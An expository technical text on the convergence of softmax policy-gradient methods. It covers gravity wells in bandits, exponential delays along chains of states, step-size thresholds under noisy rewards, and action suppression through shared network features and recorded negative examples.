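The three-action example uses a chosen starting policy. In their paper on the gravitational pull of softmax, Mei and colleagues started each run from a random policy instead. They used 20 bandits with six actions each and drew every reward uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained the learner for 30,000 updates, using exact gradients and a step size of 0.4. They classed a start as good if the best action's probability had reached 0.99 by the end, and as bad otherwise.

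In the good runs, the shortfall in reward quickly approached zero. In the bad runs, the learner stayed near a suboptimal action, and the best action's probability remained close to zero. Mei and colleagues then continued the runs until that probability reached 0.99. They report that the bad runs took many orders of magnitude longer. Their plot's logarithmic time axis runs from 6 to 15, which in natural logarithms is about 400 to 3.3 million updates, or nearly four orders of magnitude.

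Some of this spread follows from the experiment's design. Mei and colleagues sorted the runs by outcome, so every bad run took more than 30,000 updates by definition. The rewards also varied between runs, so a run could be slow because of a small reward gap as well as a bad start. By the two-action formula, a learner that starts at even odds between the two best actions needs more than 30,000 updates to reach 0.99 if their rewards differ by less than about 0.0045. But six uniformly drawn rewards produce a gap that small less than 3 percent of the time, so tiny gaps alone can explain few of the bad runs.

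The learner can also encounter more than one trap. In an example with five actions, Mei and colleagues found that each of three suboptimal corners could attract the policy and produce a plateau in the reward. They call these corners softmax gravity wells. The name suits the plateaus, but harmful actions cause the attraction. As those actions disappear, the corner stops attracting the policy, and a rare action then recovers slowly.

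### States, discounting and horizon

Many reinforcement-learning problems involve a sequence of choices. A state is the situation in which the learner makes a choice, and each action produces a reward and leads to another state. In the simplest case, the learner keeps a separate set of logits for each state, so an update in one state does not directly change the action probabilities in another.

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k. These weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which indicates roughly how many steps ahead matter. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. A bandit has one state and no later rewards, so γ is zero and the effective horizon is 1.

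The value of an action now includes the discounted rewards that follow it, assuming the learner continues with its current policy. The advantage is this value minus the average value of the current policy in the same state. The exact gradient for action a in state s is

d(s) × π(a|s) × advantage(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time the learner spends in state s. In a chain of decisions, an action's gradient is therefore multiplied by two small factors, the action's own probability and the frequency of the state where it is available.

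An action's advantage also depends on what the learner does afterwards. An action may lead to an excellent outcome if the learner chooses well later, but to a poor one under its current policy. The exact gradient then lowers the action's logit, even without faulty rewards or an unlucky draw, because the penalty is correct for the current policy.

### Why delays compound along a chain

Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022) isolate this effect with a thought experiment in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They first prove that if a two-action learner starts from equal probabilities and makes n updates toward the wrong action, it needs at least n updates with the values reversed to get back to equal probabilities. This is the discrete version of the earlier result that fall and recovery take equal time. If the step size shrinks in proportion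 to 1/√t, recovery takes at least 3n − 4√n + 1 updates.

They then arrange two-action decisions in a chain. In the last state, the right action has the higher value from the beginning. In every earlier state, the wrong action has the higher value until the next state has begun to favour the right one. The last state needs one update. The state before it has learned the wrong action for one update and needs at least one more to undo the mistake. The state before that has learned the wrong action for two updates, so it needs at least two more. Each additional state at least doubles the time, so a chain of |S| states takes at least 2^(|S|−1) updates. A chain of 20 decisions takes at least 524,288 updates.

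Laroche and Tachet des Combes warn that the domino setting exaggerates the difficulty. Real action values don't reverse all at once, and a problem that behaved this way would need rewards as large as 2^(|S|−1). The researchers therefore also tested a more ordinary chain, in which the learner could either jump off for an immediate reward or keep walking. Jumping off at the first state was worth 80 percent as much as walking to the end. As they lengthened the chain, the softmax policy gradient was much slower to find the better policy than several other update rules.

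In another experiment with seven states, they added a third action that ended the walk with no reward. The softmax policy gradient was very slow even on this short chain, which they attribute to a gravity well. The result fits the bandit analysis, since a worthless third action raises the advantage of jumping off. But their learner estimated the action values from experience, so estimation errors may also have contributed.

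### The exponential lower bound

*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* proves that a chain can cause extreme delays even with exact gradients, bounded rewards and equal starting probabilities. The proof constructs a chain with at most three actions per state. If the states are numbered from the end of the chain, the choices in a typical state s are roughly these:

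| Action | Immediate reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | about 0.5 | nothing more |
| Continue | 0 | the learner moves toward state s − 1 |
| Gamble | slightly less than for stopping | a small chance of moving toward state s − 2, otherwise nothing more |

In each state between these, the learner can again stop for a reward of about 0.5 or continue. At the end of the chain, the right action gives a reward of nearly 1 and the wrong one nearly −1. The best policy is to continue in every state and then choose the right action. Initially, however, the learner chooses the two final actions equally often, so its expected reward from reaching the end is about zero. Stopping for 0.5 is better under that policy, so the gradient penalizes continuing.

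The final states also take a long time to learn, because the construction contains many copies of them and each copy receives only a small share of the updates. The learning time is proportional to |S|/η, where |S| is the number of states and η is the step size. Meanwhile, the probability of continuing keeps falling in the states further back.

If the learner takes time T to learn state s − 2, it takes at least about T^1.5 to learn state s, in suitably scaled units and ignoring constants.

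1. Until time T, the gradient penalizes continuing in state s. The logit for continuing falls to about −½ log T or lower.
2. Once the learner has mastered state s − 2, the small chance of reaching it makes gambling slightly better than stopping. Gambling takes over, and the logit for stopping falls to about the same level as the logit for continuing.
3. The three logits always sum to zero, so the logit for gambling rises to about log T. The probability of continuing is then about exp(−½ log T − log T) = T^(−3/2).
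4. By then the learner has made enough progress in state s − 1 for continuing to become the best action in state s. The time to recover is proportional to 1 divided by its probability, which is T^(3/2).

If T is 10,000, for example, the probability of continuing falls to about one in a million, and recovery takes on the order of a million units of time. If stopping and continuing were the only actions, their logits would be near +½ log T and −½ log T, the probability of continuing would be about 1/T, and recovery would take about as long as the decline, as in the domino chain. The third action changes this because stopping becomes the harmful action at the corner where gambling leads. While the learner abandons stopping, the logit for gambling rises and the best action becomes even rarer.

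Every two states further from the end multiply the exponent by 1.5. After ten such steps it is about 58. The number of steps in the chain is proportional to the effective horizon, so the full bound on the number of updates is

|S|^(2^Ω(1/(1−γ))) / η

Ω(1/(1 − γ)) is a quantity that grows at least in proportion to the effective horizon, so the horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent. The theorem holds for discount factors above 0.96, step sizes below (1 − γ)²/5 and a sufficiently large number of states. Under these conditions, there is some problem of this kind on which the learner cannot bring its average shortfall down to 0.07 any sooner, even though all rewards lie between −1 and 1.

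The number of states must be at least a constant times (1 − γ)^(−6). The theorem does not specify the constant, but the values in the proof would require more than 10^40 states. The theorem therefore establishes how the worst case scales, but does not predict the training time of any practical system. Experiments by Laroche and Tachet des Combes on short chains indicate that the underlying mechanism can occur with far fewer states.

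The constructed problem is also easy for a method that works backwards. Exact value iteration, which repeatedly computes each state's value from the values of the states that follow it, solves the problem in |S| steps, as Klein, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Structure Matters*. They propose training one decision at a time with a softmax policy gradient, from last to first, starting each decision from equal probabilities and holding all later decisions fixed. With exact gradients, the number of updates needed then grows at most roughly as the fourth power of the effective horizon. Their method still multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, but it avoids the exponential delay because it trains each decision only after the later ones have improved.

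### Why the chain bound does not apply to bandits

The exponential lower bound concerns the horizon and the number of states, and the theorem requires a horizon above 25. A bandit has a horizon of 1, so the theorem does not show that a bandit learner takes exponential time to leave a suboptimal corner. Papers that cite it for slow escape in bandits combine two different results.

Mei and Osband do this when they cite it for the claim that softmax policy gradient can take exponential time to escape suboptimal corners. They do so again when they describe the growth of escape time with 1/Δ in their three-action bandit as consistent with it. Their experiment shows a severe delay, but the quadratic term in the escape formula accounts for that delay without any exponential dependence on the gap.

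The role of the starting conditions also differs. When a three-action bandit starts with equal probabilities, the earlier bound of 5K²/t limits its shortfall to 45/t. The learner in the chain theorem also starts with equal probabilities, but its own updates make the best action rare. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* draws a similar distinction. It describes the earlier bandit result as evidence about poorly initialized learners, and says that result did not address the effect of a large number of states.

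## How chance penalizes a good action, and whether it returns

Noisy rewards can make a good action rare even when nothing is wrong with the reward signal. The best action sometimes gets low rewards several times in a row by chance, and the learner lowers its logit each time. With any constant step size, the plain sampled update eventually recovers with probability one, but recovery can take far longer than the run lasts. The step size largely determines how often recovery outlasts the run.

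Suppose the better of two actions pays +1 with probability 0.55 and −1 with probability 0.45, for a mean of 0.1, and the other action always pays 0. If the learner uses no baseline, draws of the other action change nothing, while each draw of the better action moves its log-odds up or down by 2η(1 − p), where η is the step size and p is the better action's probability. With a step size of 0.2, p falls from 0.5 to 0.28 if the first four draws of the better action all pay −1, which happens in about 4 percent of runs. The expected update still favours the better action, but the learner now draws it less often and so takes longer to learn that it is better.

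### What the convergence theorems promise

The standard analysis of noisy gradient methods compares an update's average progress with the harm from its noise. The progress is proportional to the step size η times the squared length of the exact gradient, and the harm is usually bounded by a constant times η². Near a corner, the gradient vanishes but this bound doesn't, so earlier proofs reduced the step size over time, which slowed learning.

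*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* shows that this reduction is unnecessary. The noise fades near a corner, and the curvature of the average reward is at most three times the length of the gradient, so progress outweighs noise everywhere if the constant step size is small enough. The policy then converges to the best action with probability one, and its shortfall in reward shrinks like 1/t.

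*Small steps no more* (2024), by several of the same researchers, removes the limit on the step size. For any constant step size, the best action's probability approaches 1 with probability one, as long as no two actions have the same mean reward. The result is surprising because a large step size can make an update lower the average reward in expectation.

### Why the learner never settles on one action forever

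The proof first shows that the learner cannot draw a single action forever. Suppose that from some round onward it draws only action i.

1. A standard result in probability, the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, states that the learner draws an action infinitely often exactly when the action's probabilities, added up over all rounds, have an infinite sum. The probabilities of all the other actions must therefore have finite sums.
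2. When the learner does not draw an action, its logit changes by at most η times its probability times the largest possible reward. The total change is finite, so the logits of the other actions stay bounded.
3. Each draw of action i changes its own logit by η(1 − π(i)) times the reward. Since 1 − π(i) is the combined probability of the other actions, this total is finite too.
4. If every logit stays bounded, every probability stays above some positive number. The probabilities then have infinite sums, and the learner draws every action infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

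The factor 1 − π(i) is essential. As an action approaches certainty, each further reward raises its logit by less, so the combined probability of the others cannot fall faster than about 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite. (The natural policy gradient lacks this brake and can commit to a wrong action forever.)

With two actions, the learner therefore draws both infinitely often. The better action's logit rises on average in every round, and the proof shows that this trend eventually outweighs the noise. With more actions, further arguments rule out the learner alternating forever among inferior actions.

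### A certain return with no limit on the wait

The theorem describes the limit of an infinite run and sets no deadline. Suppose an early penalty leaves the learner drawing only the worse of two actions, which pays exactly 1 each time. After t such rounds, the better action's probability is about 1/(2ηt). The chance of reaching round t₂ without drawing it, given that the learner has not drawn it by round t₁, is about

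(t₁/t₂)^(1/(2η))

The chance of still waiting tends to zero as t₂ grows, so the learner is certain to draw the better action eventually. With a step size of 0.5, half of the learners waiting at round 1,000 are still waiting at round 2,000, and 1 percent at round 100,000. This chance falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite. With a step size of 5, half of those waiting at round 1,000 are still waiting after about a million rounds.

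Baudry and colleagues make the same point with a different algorithm. It tries each action once, then chooses the one with the best average so far, except that in round t it picks at random with probability 1/(t log t). These probabilities sum to infinity, so the algorithm tries every action infinitely often and converges to the best. However, the probability that it makes no random choice in n rounds falls only like 1/log n. In such a run, the algorithm can neglect the best action throughout if its first reward was poor, so the expected regret is at least of order n/log n.

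One unlucky draw can make a softmax learner with a very large step size stop choosing the better action for thousands of rounds. Suppose the better of two actions pays +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, while the other always pays 0. With a step size of 10, a −1 the first time the better action is drawn reduces its probability to about 1 in 22,000. The learner then has a 64 percent chance of never drawing it again in 10,000 rounds. Since the better action's first reward is −1 in a quarter of runs, about 16 percent of runs lose an average of half a unit of reward in almost every round.

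### A possible flaw in the earlier regret bound

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* also states a finite-time guarantee that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if the step size is at most Δ²/(40K^(3/2)), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best mean rewards. Baudry and colleagues identify a possible flaw in the proof.

The proof requires a lower bound on the learner's average progress, which depends on the shortfall in reward in a given round and the lowest probability that the best action has at any time in the run. The proof averages these two quantities separately, as if they were independent. But a round in which the best action is very improbable has a large shortfall and also lowers the minimum probability for the run. Large shortfalls therefore tend to occur in the runs with the least progress, so the proof overstates the average progress.

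Baudry and colleagues repair the argument by using the average of 1/p², where p is the best action's probability in a given round. Rare runs in which p becomes very small can dominate this average. If p falls to 1/n in one run out of n, that run alone adds n to the average, which makes the regret bound useless. For two actions, they prove that the average never exceeds 4, so regret is at most 8 log(n)/η + 1 and the original conclusion holds. They know of no simple extension to more actions.

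Lattimore calls the issue small and expects that a corrected proof would still give regret that grows like a power of log n. The objection concerns the speed of learning, not eventual convergence, which *Small steps no more* proves by a different route. The convergence theorem of the 2023 paper contained a separate, earlier mistake, which its authors have since corrected.

### Splitting the regret into two parts

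For two actions, Baudry and colleagues find almost exactly how large the step size can be. Each round adds Δ(1 − p) to the expected regret, and they split 1 − p as follows:

1 − p = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²

Nearly all of the total comes from p(1 − p) when p is 0.99, and from (1 − p)² when p is 0.01. Each part, summed over the run and multiplied by Δ, gives one kind of regret. The p(1 − p) part gives the post-convergence regret, which is the reward lost by occasionally drawing the worse action after learning has succeeded. The (1 − p)² part gives the failure regret, which is the reward lost by neglecting the better action.

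The post-convergence regret grows at most like log n for every constant step size. The better action's logit rises by ηΔp(1 − p) per round on average, so this part of the regret equals the logit's expected final value divided by η. The expected odds in favour of the better action rise by at most a constant per round, so the logit's expected value grows at most like log n.

Failure regret depends on the odds against the better action, (1 − p)/p. Their expected change in one round is at most

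−2η(1 − p)² × (Δ − ηC)

where C is a number slightly above 1 when η is small. The reward gap Δ lowers the odds, and noise raises them. Noise has this effect because equal steps up and down in log-odds don't cancel in the odds themselves. A step of 0.4 multiplies the odds by 1.49 in one direction and 0.67 in the other, and the average of these is 1.08.

If ηC is less than Δ, the odds against the better action fall on average in every round, whatever the current policy. They start at 1 and cannot go below zero, so their total expected fall is at most 1. Over the whole run, therefore,

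expected sum of (1 − p)² ≤ 1/(2η(Δ − ηC))

This limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds. Bad luck still occurs, but its total expected cost is finite. The complete bound on regret is

log(1 + 4ηΔn)/(2η) + Δ/(2η(Δ − ηC))

With Δ = 0.1, the bound applies to step sizes up to just under 0.094. For a step size of 0.05 and 20,000 rounds, it allows about 60 units of post-convergence regret and 21 units of failure regret. Choosing at random would produce 1,000 units of regret.

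Choosing such a step size requires some knowledge of Δ. If only the length of the run, n, is known, Baudry and colleagues suggest a step size of √(log(n)/n), or 0.022 for 20,000 rounds. Regret is then at most of order √(n log n) for any gap, a weaker guarantee than logarithmic regret.

### How an unlucky stretch becomes permanent

Baudry and colleagues then show that a larger step size can fail. They use the bandit from the start of this section, in which the better action gives a reward of +1 or −1 with mean Δ and the other always gives 0. The argument is easiest to follow with Δ = 0.1, a step size of 0.2 and 20,000 rounds.

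1. **The point of no return.** Suppose p falls to 1/(2n), or 1 in 40,000. The learner then has at least an even chance of never drawing the better action again during the run, because draws of the other action leave p unchanged. In that case it loses 0.1 per round until the end.
2. **The distance to it.** From even odds, the log-odds must fall by about log(2n) = 10.6. Near the corner each −1 lowers them by about 0.4, so the learner must receive about 27 more −1s than +1s.
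3. **The likeliest route.** The chance of 27 consecutive −1s is about 4 in 10 billion. A long mediocre stretch is far more likely. If the better action averages −0.1 instead of +0.1 over about 265 draws, the −1s outnumber the +1s by the required amount. Apart from smaller factors, the probability of such a stretch is about 0.005.
4. **The order of the rewards.** A reward moves the log-odds less when p is large, so the order of the +1s and −1s also matters. The proof therefore starts with a short streak of −1s and requires the +1s never to outnumber the −1s after that. These conditions reduce the probability only by powers of log n.

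For a run of n rounds, the probability of this sequence of events falls roughly like n^(−λ/η), where

λ = ½ log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ))

For small gaps λ is close to Δ. A failed run costs about Δn, so expected regret grows at least roughly like

n^(1 − λ/η)

whenever η is larger than λ. With Δ = 0.1, λ is 0.1003. At a step size of 0.2, the exponent is 1 − 0.1003/0.2 = 0.498, so regret grows at least almost as fast as √n. (The summary in the paper uses a simpler but looser formula that gives 0.444.) At a step size of 0.5, the exponent is 0.80.

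The upper bound covers step sizes slightly below Δ and the lower bound covers those slightly above it, leaving only a narrow range undecided. Baudry and colleagues conjecture that, near the threshold, the expected value of (1 − p)² falls like t^(−Δ/η) on hard problems. When η exceeds Δ, this decay is too slow for the total failure regret to stay finite.

The threshold also explains why an analysis of exact gradients does not reveal the danger. With two actions and small steps, the exact gradient always raises p, and the step size only sets the speed. With sampled gradients, p follows a random walk with an upward trend. Doubling the step size doubles both the trend and the size of each random step, but also halves the number of unlucky draws needed to bring p down to the threshold.

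### Successful and failed runs

Baudry and colleagues simulated a similar bandit in which both actions gave rewards of +1 or −1, with means of 0.1 and 0. They ran the learner 10,000 times at each of four step sizes and counted the runs with higher regret than choosing at random.

| Step size | After 5,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
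| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

Failed runs recover, but slowly at the larger step sizes. Under the conjectured rate, quadrupling the number of rounds multiplies the share of failures by 4^(−Δ/η), which is 0.5 at a step size of 0.2 and 0.76 at a step size of 0.5. The observed ratios are 0.47 and 0.78, which supports the conjecture. At the conjectured rate, halving the share of failures at a step size of 0.5 takes 32 times as many rounds.

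The 3.6 percent failure rate at a step size of 0.2 is well above the 0.5 percent estimated for the unlucky stretch, because the simulation also counts failures that are less extreme, and noise in the other action's rewards can also mislead the learner.

A second simulation used ten actions. The best gave a reward of +1 or −1 with mean 0.1, the second-best always gave 0, and the other eight always gave −1. After 20,000 rounds, the runs formed two groups. In the successful group, regret was roughly proportional to log(n)/η, so larger steps gave lower regret. In the failed group, the learner had neglected the best action throughout. About 30 percent of runs failed at a step size of 0.5, and very few runs at any step size fell between the groups. An average over runs therefore describes almost none of them. Someone who tunes the step size on a handful of runs may choose a large value that happened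 to succeed.

### Why more actions require smaller steps

In the ten-action simulation, only step sizes of 0.01 and 0.02 produced logarithmic average regret. A step size of 0.05 was too large, although it would have been safe with two actions. Baudry and colleagues conjecture that the threshold for K actions is near 2Δ/K, which is 0.02 here.

They prove part of this dependence on K. The best action gets the same update whether it competes with one rival or with many identical rivals that have the same total probability. The learner therefore becomes confident equally fast in both cases, but with many rivals it has tried each one fewer times.

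The proof starts from an easy bandit in which the best action always gives a reward of 0 and every other action always gives −Δ. The learner's regret there is about log(n)/η, however many actions there are. Under Lai and Robbins's classical lower bound, any learner with low regret on all problems must test each inferior action a number of times proportional to log n. A learner that tests them less often than this in the easy bandit must do badly on some other problem. With Δ = 0.1 and 100 actions, a learner with a step size above about 0.02 therefore cannot have logarithmic regret on every problem. When all inferior actions have the same gap, Baudry and colleagues also prove logarithmic regret for step sizes up to about 2Δ/(K + 2).

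### How chance selects between two near-equal actions

Lattimore shows that a mixture of good and bad actions can be much more dangerous. Suppose the rewards of the two best actions differ by a small gap Δ, and many other actions have rewards one unit below the best. As in the self-trapping described earlier, the bad actions push up the logits of the two best, and the logit of the more probable one rises faster, so any small difference between their logits grows.

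Lattimore follows the difference between the best action's logit and the runner-up's. Let s be the total rise in their two logits. While the difference is small, it is approximately normally distributed with

mean 2Δ(e^(s/2) − 1) and variance η(e^s − 1)

if the leaders' rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The mean reflects the true gap, and the variance reflects luck. The mean and the standard deviation both grow like e^(s/2), so waiting doesn't make the true gap stand out more clearly from the noise. Their ratio settles at 2Δ/√η, and the true gap reliably determines the winner only if η is small compared with Δ².

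With Δ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the ratio is 0.89, and the wrong action has about a 19 percent chance of getting ahead under the approximation. The chance falls to about 2 percent at a step size of 0.01, which equals Δ², and is negligible at 0.001.

Once the difference reaches about 1, it stops growing exponentially in s and grows roughly in proportion to s. If the runner-up is ahead, almost all of the further rise is in its logit, while the best action's logit stays near zero. Once the bad actions are negligible, the learner effectively has two actions and a very unfavourable starting policy. The best action then recovers at the slow rate calculated earlier for two actions.

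Lattimore proves that expected regret on this problem is proportional to nΔ if η is between a constant times Δ² and a constant divided by K. The learner is then no better, up to a constant factor, than one that always picks the runner-up. The proof uses the continuous-time model and needs a number of actions proportional to log(n/Δ). Because the logits sum to zero, the bad actions' logits must fall as the leaders' logits rise. When there are many bad actions, each one's logit falls only a little, so together they help the winner for longer.

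Lattimore also simulated the ordinary round-by-round learner on this problem, with Δ = 0.002, and found the same chance-driven selection. The corresponding simulation with three actions suggests that the trap does need more than three.

### How small a step size is enough

In the same paper, Lattimore proves that a step size η of at most Δ²/(8 log(2n²)) keeps regret below a constant times K log(K) log(n)/η. At this step size, the best action's logit is very unlikely to fall more than Δ/2 below any other. The guarantee relies on preventing the best action from being suppressed, so it doesn't require the learner to recover from suppression.

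Lattimore's later paper proves a similar result for the ordinary round-by-round update with rewards between 0 and 1. The step size must be at most

Δ²/(120 Δ_max log(nK))

where Δ_max is the gap between the best and worst actions. If all the inferior actions are equally bad, Δ_max equals Δ and the limit is proportional to Δ instead of Δ². Lattimore also points out that the danger is greatest early in training, before the best action has built up a lead. A step size that increases over time could therefore speed up learning, but the learner can't observe when the lead is large enough.

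In July 2026, Jia and Ouyang proved logarithmic regret for much larger step sizes. In continuous time with unit noise, their result holds for any step size below 2Δ/K, which matches the threshold Baudry and colleagues conjectured. For the ordinary update with rewards between 0 and 1, a step size of Δ/(2K) is small enough. Their proof combines the odds of every group of inferior actions against the best one into a single quantity that falls on average at every update.

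The table compares these results for Δ = 0.1. Every row except the two-action row assumes ten actions, a largest gap of 1 and 20,000 rounds.

| Source | Largest step size covered | Value in the example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Small steps no more* | No limit | Any | Eventual convergence |
| *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* | Δ²/(40K^(3/2)) | 0.000008 | Logarithmic regret, with the proof in doubt for more than two actions |
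| Baudry and colleagues, two actions | Slightly below Δ | 0.094 | Logarithmic regret |
| Lattimore, round-by-round update | Δ²/(120 Δ_max log(nK)) | 0.000007 | Regret of order K log(K) log(n)/η |
| Jia and Ouyang, round-by-round update | Δ/(2K) | 0.005 | Logarithmic regret plus a constant that grows exponentially with K |

Jia and Ouyang's result is compatible with Lattimore's lower bound, even though Δ/(2K) can be much larger than Δ², because the constant in their bound is so large. In the ten-action example it is about 7 × 10¹⁴, so the bound is informative only for runs of roughly 10¹⁵ rounds or more. Lattimore's lower bound requires K to be at least proportional to log(n/Δ), so it covers only runs up to a length that grows exponentially with K, the number of actions. Over those runs, Jia and Ouyang's constant is larger than the regret that Lattimore proves. The learner's regret can therefore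 grow linearly for a very long time and still be logarithmic in the end.

Lattimore's upper bound has a similar weakness in short runs. With a step size of 0.000007, log(n)/η is about 1.4 million, while a learner can lose at most 20,000 units of reward in 20,000 rounds. Neither bound is enough to tell whether a step size is safe for a run of that length.

The results also appear to conflict on how the step size should depend on the number of actions, K. Baudry and colleagues prove that it must shrink like 1/K, but Lattimore's limit depends on K only logarithmically. Lattimore explains that the 1/K requirement applies to a step size that stays fixed as the number of rounds goes to infinity, whereas Lattimore's step size is chosen for a run of known length and is smaller for longer runs.

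## Penalties that reach an action without sampling it

So far, the learner has had to sample an action to penalize it. Penalties therefore become less frequent as the action grows rare, and its probability falls only about as fast as 1/t. This slowdown is weaker when a neural network shares parameters between states, because a penalty in one state can lower the action's probability in another state that the learner has never visited. The slowdown disappears when the learner trains on recorded examples, because it can then apply the same penalty at every update, however rare the action has become.

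### Suppression through shared parameters

Many environments have actions that work only in certain states. In Craftax, a survival game used as a benchmark, the agent can descend to the next floor only if it has killed eight monsters and is standing on a down ladder. Otherwise, the action does nothing and earns a reward of 0. It still wastes a step, so its advantage is negative and the gradient lowers its logit.

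Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analyse how these penalties affect the states where the action is needed. They assume that the logit of action a in state s is

z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a

Here φ(s) is a list of features, which are numbers that describe the state s, and w_a is a list of adjustable weights for action a. In a neural network, the features are the outputs of the last layer before the logits. All states share the same weights, so an update in one state changes the action's logit in every state with similar features.

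Suppose a is invalid in every state visited so far. One exact-gradient update with step size η then lowers its logit in an unvisited state s* by

κ = η φ(s*) · E[π(a|s) |A(s, a)| φ(s)]

where E is an average over the visited states and A(s, a) is the action's advantage there. Let K_T be the sum of these reductions over T updates. If all n actions start with equal probability, then

π_T(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K_T)/n

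The proof relies on the logit changes summing to zero across actions in every state. Because the exponential function is convex, the softmax denominator cannot fall below its starting value. When an action's logit falls by K_T, its probability therefore falls by a factor of at least e^(K_T).

The theorem has two conditions:

- In every visited state, action a is worse than the best valid action by some positive margin.
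- The features of s* have a positive inner product with the weighted average of the visited features in the formula for κ.

The second condition is easy to meet because many networks use units that never output negative numbers, and two lists of such outputs have a positive inner product whenever at least one unit is active in both.

A learner with separate logits for each state would reach s* with the action's probability still at 1/n. A learner with shared weights needs at least n e^(K_T) visits to s* on average to sample the action once, if nothing else changes.

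### Why the decline may follow a power law

Zabounidis and colleagues' bound is exponential in K_T, although they describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, T. K_T need not grow in proportion to T, because κ contains the factor π(a|s). As the action becomes rare in the visited states, the penalties there weaken, and so does their effect on s*.

Their own bound limits how fast K_T can grow. Suppose all visited states have the same features, of length 1, and no advantage exceeds R in size. If the action's logit has fallen by K in the visited states, its probability there is at most e^(−K)/n. K therefore grows by at most ηR e^(−K)/n per update, and for small steps

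K ≤ log(1 + ηRT/n)

The logit at s* falls by ρK, where ρ is the inner product of the features of s* with those of the visited states. K_T therefore grows at most like ρ log T, and the bound on the probability falls no faster than a power of T. If the visited states have different features, all of length 1 and with inner products of at least m, the same argument gives K_T ≤ (1/m) log(1 + mηRT/n), which is still logarithmic in T.

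The probability also follows a power law in a simple case. Suppose there are 43 actions, as in Craftax, and in the visited states one of them earns 1 more than each of the others. The table shows the probability of one of the worse actions under the exact gradient. Time is again the number of updates multiplied by the step size.

| Time | Visited states | Unvisited state, ρ = 0.8 | Unvisited state, ρ = 0.5 |
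|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 43 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 240 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 700 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 4.3 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,100 |

Each tenfold increase in time makes the action about six times rarer in the unvisited state s* when ρ is 0.8, and about three times rarer when ρ is 0.5. If the feature vector of s* is longer than those of the visited states, ρ can exceed 1, and the action can become rarer at s* than in any state where the learner has penalized it.

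The theorem's bound is very loose in this example. At time 1,000 with ρ = 0.8, the upper bound on the probability is about 1 in 52, while the true value is 1 in 4,900. The bound counts only the fall in the action's own logit, but most of the decline in probability comes from the rise in the leading action's logit. Zabounidis and colleagues say their measured feature correlations confirm that the bound is tight in practice. Those correlations support the second condition, but they do not measure how close the bound is to the true probability.

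### Measurements in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each batch of data can change the policy. They compared ordinary training with action masking, which removes invalid actions from the softmax so that those actions receive no probability or gradient.

In Craftax without masking, the probability of descending in states where it was valid fell from 1 in 43 to below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1 in 100 for more than 100 million frames. In Corridor-5, a navigation task from the MiniHack benchmark, the probability of opening a door without masking fell from 1 in 11 to below 1 in 1,000. With masking, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1. The agents did reach the states measured here, so these results show suppression in rarely visited states, while the theorem concerns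 states that are never visited.

The reported 230-fold fall in the probability could be exponential or follow a power law. At the paper's training settings, 50 million frames correspond to about 12,200 gradient steps. Over that many steps, the probability would fall 230-fold if it dropped by a constant 0.045 percent per step, or if it fell in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power −0.58.

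The later recovery is easier to explain if the decline slowed. At a constant exponential rate, the probability would have reached about 4 in 10 million after 100 million frames. Even an agent that spent another 100 million frames standing on ladders would then descend only about 40 times. However, the training also included a small entropy bonus, which opposes the decline of rare actions. PPO implementations also usually use the Adam optimizer, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. This can partly offset the fading of the penalties, so an exponential decline remains possible in practice.

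Zabounidis and colleagues also measured the correlation between the network's features in states where an action was valid and states where it was not. The correlation stayed near 0.8 or higher with masking alone and fell to about 0.4 when they trained the masked network to predict which actions were valid. In a run with this prediction task but no masking, the probability of descending dropped below 1 in 1,000, then recovered to above 1 in 10 after 125 to 150 million frames. The correlation fell from about 0.75 to 0.3 at the same time. They conclude that separating the features ended the suppression, but successful descents could also have caused the features to separate.

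Suppression mainly slowed training. After a billion frames of Craftax, the largest network scored 43.9 without masking and 45.6 with it. On a simpler version of the game, the unmasked agent scored slightly higher, at 19.2 against 18.9. Masking also left agents dependent on the mask. The score of the Craftax agent trained with a mask dropped to −0.9 without it, whereas the agent that had learned to predict valid actions scored 43.2 using its own predictions.

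### Recorded negative examples

With recorded data, a learner can make an action less likely by lowering log π(a) directly. The softmax gives

∂ log π(a)/∂θ(a) = 1 − π(a)

∂ log π(a)/∂θ(b) = −π(b) for every other action b

An update with step size η therefore lowers the logit of a by η(1 − π(a)) and raises the logit of each other action b by ηπ(b). An on-policy learner makes the same change when it draws a and receives a reward 1 below the baseline, but those draws become rarer as π(a) falls. A recorded example produces the change every time the learner uses it. Once π(a) is small, each such update lowers the logit of a by nearly η, so π(a) falls exponentially in the number of updates.

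In the earlier two-action example with a step size of 0.5, an on-policy learner received about six penalties in its first 74 rounds, which reduced the action's probability to about 1 in 100. A learner that applies a recorded penalty at every update reduces it to about 10⁻⁴³ in 100 updates. It reaches a log-odds gap of 50 in 52 updates, while on-policy penalties could not produce that gap in any realistic time. If the learner then returned to on-policy training, it would practically never draw the action again.

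*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes the same problem in terms of the training objective. Each failed response in the data adds a term proportional to −log π, which has no upper limit. The learner can always improve the objective by making a failed response less likely, so the objective has no optimum.

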